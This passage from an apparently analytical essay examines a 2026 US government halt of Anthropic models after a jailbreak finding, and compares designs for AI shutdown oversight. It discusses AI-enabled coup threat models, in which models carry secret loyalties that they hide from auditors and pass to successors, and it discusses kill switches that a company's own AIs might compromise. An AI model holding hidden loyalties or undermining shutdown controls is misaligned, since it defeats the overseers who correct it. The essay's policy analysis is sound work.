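The legal basis was weak in places. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that foreign military intelligence might obtain. That second power is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered foreign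 nationals from all countries.

It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user abroad sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on its servers. Commerce itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access should count because foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions, but existing rules don't treat the mere possibility of access to the underlying technology as an export. Before the letter became public, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible". The letter's published wording made the case look weaker, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce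 adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

### The staged return

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests more often.

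Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a large allocation of computing power for government research. These measures are mostly sensible, but a regulator that relies on a company's computers has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic made these promises just after the government had shut it out of its own market, and an overseer with such a stopping power can obtain concessions that no law requires.

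The June directive could have been retaliation against Anthropic or an honest overreaction. The public facts fit both, and no published standard existed for judging the decision. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix, and Perez recounts that it also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did under protest.

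At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, said the order rested on a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because such letters don't require their approval (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

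### How AI could help a few people seize power

The June directive still needed officials to write it and a company to obey it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove much of this need for cooperation. People who seize power have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse, resign or leak the plan. If AI systems could do their work, a small group or even one person might manage without them. The three researchers worry about AI in three situations:

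- An institution's AI workforce is loyal to its leader rather than to the law.
- Someone involved in training gives a model a secret loyalty, which it may pass on to the models it helps to build.
- A few people have sole use of the most capable models, for example to plan, hack or design weapons.

A central stopping authority could make such a seizure easier, because whoever controlled it could halt every agent except their own. Early access for government testers also gives some officials the newest models before anyone else. The June executive order makes this access voluntary and limits it to 30 days, which is probably too short to matter much now but could matter more if models improved very quickly.

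The argument is about future systems, since nobody can yet replace an army or a civil service with AI. Davidson and colleagues want several groups to have access to powerful capabilities so that none can use them against the rest, but more people could then misuse them. They also want outsiders to audit models for secret loyalties, but these are hard to find in a model trained to hide them.

They would also have AI systems refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. This is in tension with corrigibility, because an agent that accepts every correction will accept an illegal one. One way to reduce the conflict is to let agents refuse orders but never resist being switched off. An agent in a ministry could then refuse to forge election records, and the minister could shut it down but not make it comply, though a replacement might agree to forge them.

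### Dividing the power

The Commerce Department wrote the June rule, applied it to one company and judged whether the fix was good enough. Even the government's technical testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are part of the department. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes separating such roles in agent economies. One branch would write the rules for each task, a second would do the task and a third would check the result before anyone could use it. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO", an online body that makes decisions under rules recorded on a blockchain.

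The principle is sound, but this version is untested, and its author works for the foundation behind the digital token that the system would use. If influence over the judges depended on holding tokens, the richest agent could buy it. Three branches also provide little protection if copies of one model run all of them.

Human institutions can also lack independence. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licences, and all three answer to the same president. In June, that process would have given a say to the Defense Department, which was already in a dispute with Anthropic. A state government is more independent. California has set up its own review of federal supply-chain designations, which DLA Piper (2026) says may matter to companies that want state contracts. But California can't lift a federal export order. If California gains its own shutdown power, Anthropic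 will need both governments to agree before it can run its models.

### Licensed verifiers

Governments could leave much of the technical work of oversight to private regulators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private firms to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. Competition among these regulators should encourage better methods of oversight, but it could also reward the most lenient firm.

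Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised California on the recommendations it published in November 2026. The governor had asked for them in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told officials to study four changes to state law:

- independent verifiers working inside the large labs
- independent checks of the safety reports that companies must file
- a kill switch that verifiers test regularly
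- a wider duty to report incidents in which people lose control of an AI system

The resulting plan would let the state revoke a verifier's licence. It also suggests that officials could assign verifiers to companies, which is probably more important. Suppose a verifier would lose a $2 million contract by criticising a client, and the state rechecks one audit in ten. The threat of losing the licence outweighs the temptation to stay quiet only if the licence is worth more than $20 million to the verifier. If the state assigns the work and the client can't end the contract, most of that temptation disappears.

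Verifiers would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In the June dispute, a verifier already familiar with Fable 5 could have run Amazon's test on other models within a day or so. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. The scale would make decisions more consistent, but if governments adopted it unchanged, the largest companies would have written the test for halting their own models.

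These institutions will take time to build. California has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers, but in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says he thinks limits on AI that builds its own successors must be in place within three to nine months. He also supports the plan's requirement for kill switches that a company's own AIs can't compromise. This requirement addresses capture by agents more directly than a licence does.

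### Courts and conditions for restarting

Courts are independent of both the company and the regulator, but they are slow. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls seven days later.

The company that a stop hurts most may also be reluctant to go to court. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. A right of appeal is therefore more useful if customers can also use it and judges can see secret evidence in private.

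California's proposal would let officials halt a model without first going to court, on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it when the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate the incident.

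Under this standard, officials in June might have had to explain why a better filter or a temporary block on coding requests wasn't enough. The conditions for restarting matter just as much. Perez notes that the June models came back in stages as evidence accumulated. But Anthropic had to negotiate the conditions while its models were offline. With conditions published in advance, it could have started on the fix the same evening, and officials would have found it harder to add unrelated demands.

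### More vetoes or a faster response

Each extra approval required makes abuse harder but delays a justified halt. Suppose three overseers consider a request to halt an agent. Each approves 10% of unjustified requests and 90% of justified ones, independently of the others. Their decision times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six hours. The last two columns assume that all three approve, and that the leader starts with a 20% share and its holdings grow 5 percentage points an hour faster than its rivals', as in the growth model from the first section.

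| Approvals needed | Unjustified halts approved | Justified halts approved | Average wait | Leader's share by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 99.9% | 2 hours | 22% |
| Two of three | 3% | 97% | 5 hours | 24% |
| All three | 0.1% | 73% | 11 hours | 30% |

Requiring two of three overseers to agree to a halt is a good compromise. Requiring all three does more harm through missed emergencies than through delays, since more than a quarter of justified halts never happen. Having several overseers helps less if they all rely on the same evidence. Three agencies reading only Amazon's report could all have made the same mistake.

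An overseer can also act first and collect approvals afterwards. If any one of the three could order a three-day halt, and a longer one needed a second approval, the first order would take two hours on average. About 90% of unjustified halts would end after three days, while about 97% of justified ones would continue. The rules would have to forbid a new order based on the same evidence, or one official could keep an agent offline indefinitely. A small firm could lose customers even in three days, so it should get compensation if the halt had no reasonable basis.

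These vetoes don't help against an overseer captured by a leading company, because such an overseer does harm by refusing to act. Letting any one of several overseers start a short halt would help. So would requiring overseers to record every serious warning and give written reasons for any they dismiss. A court or legislature could later read these records.
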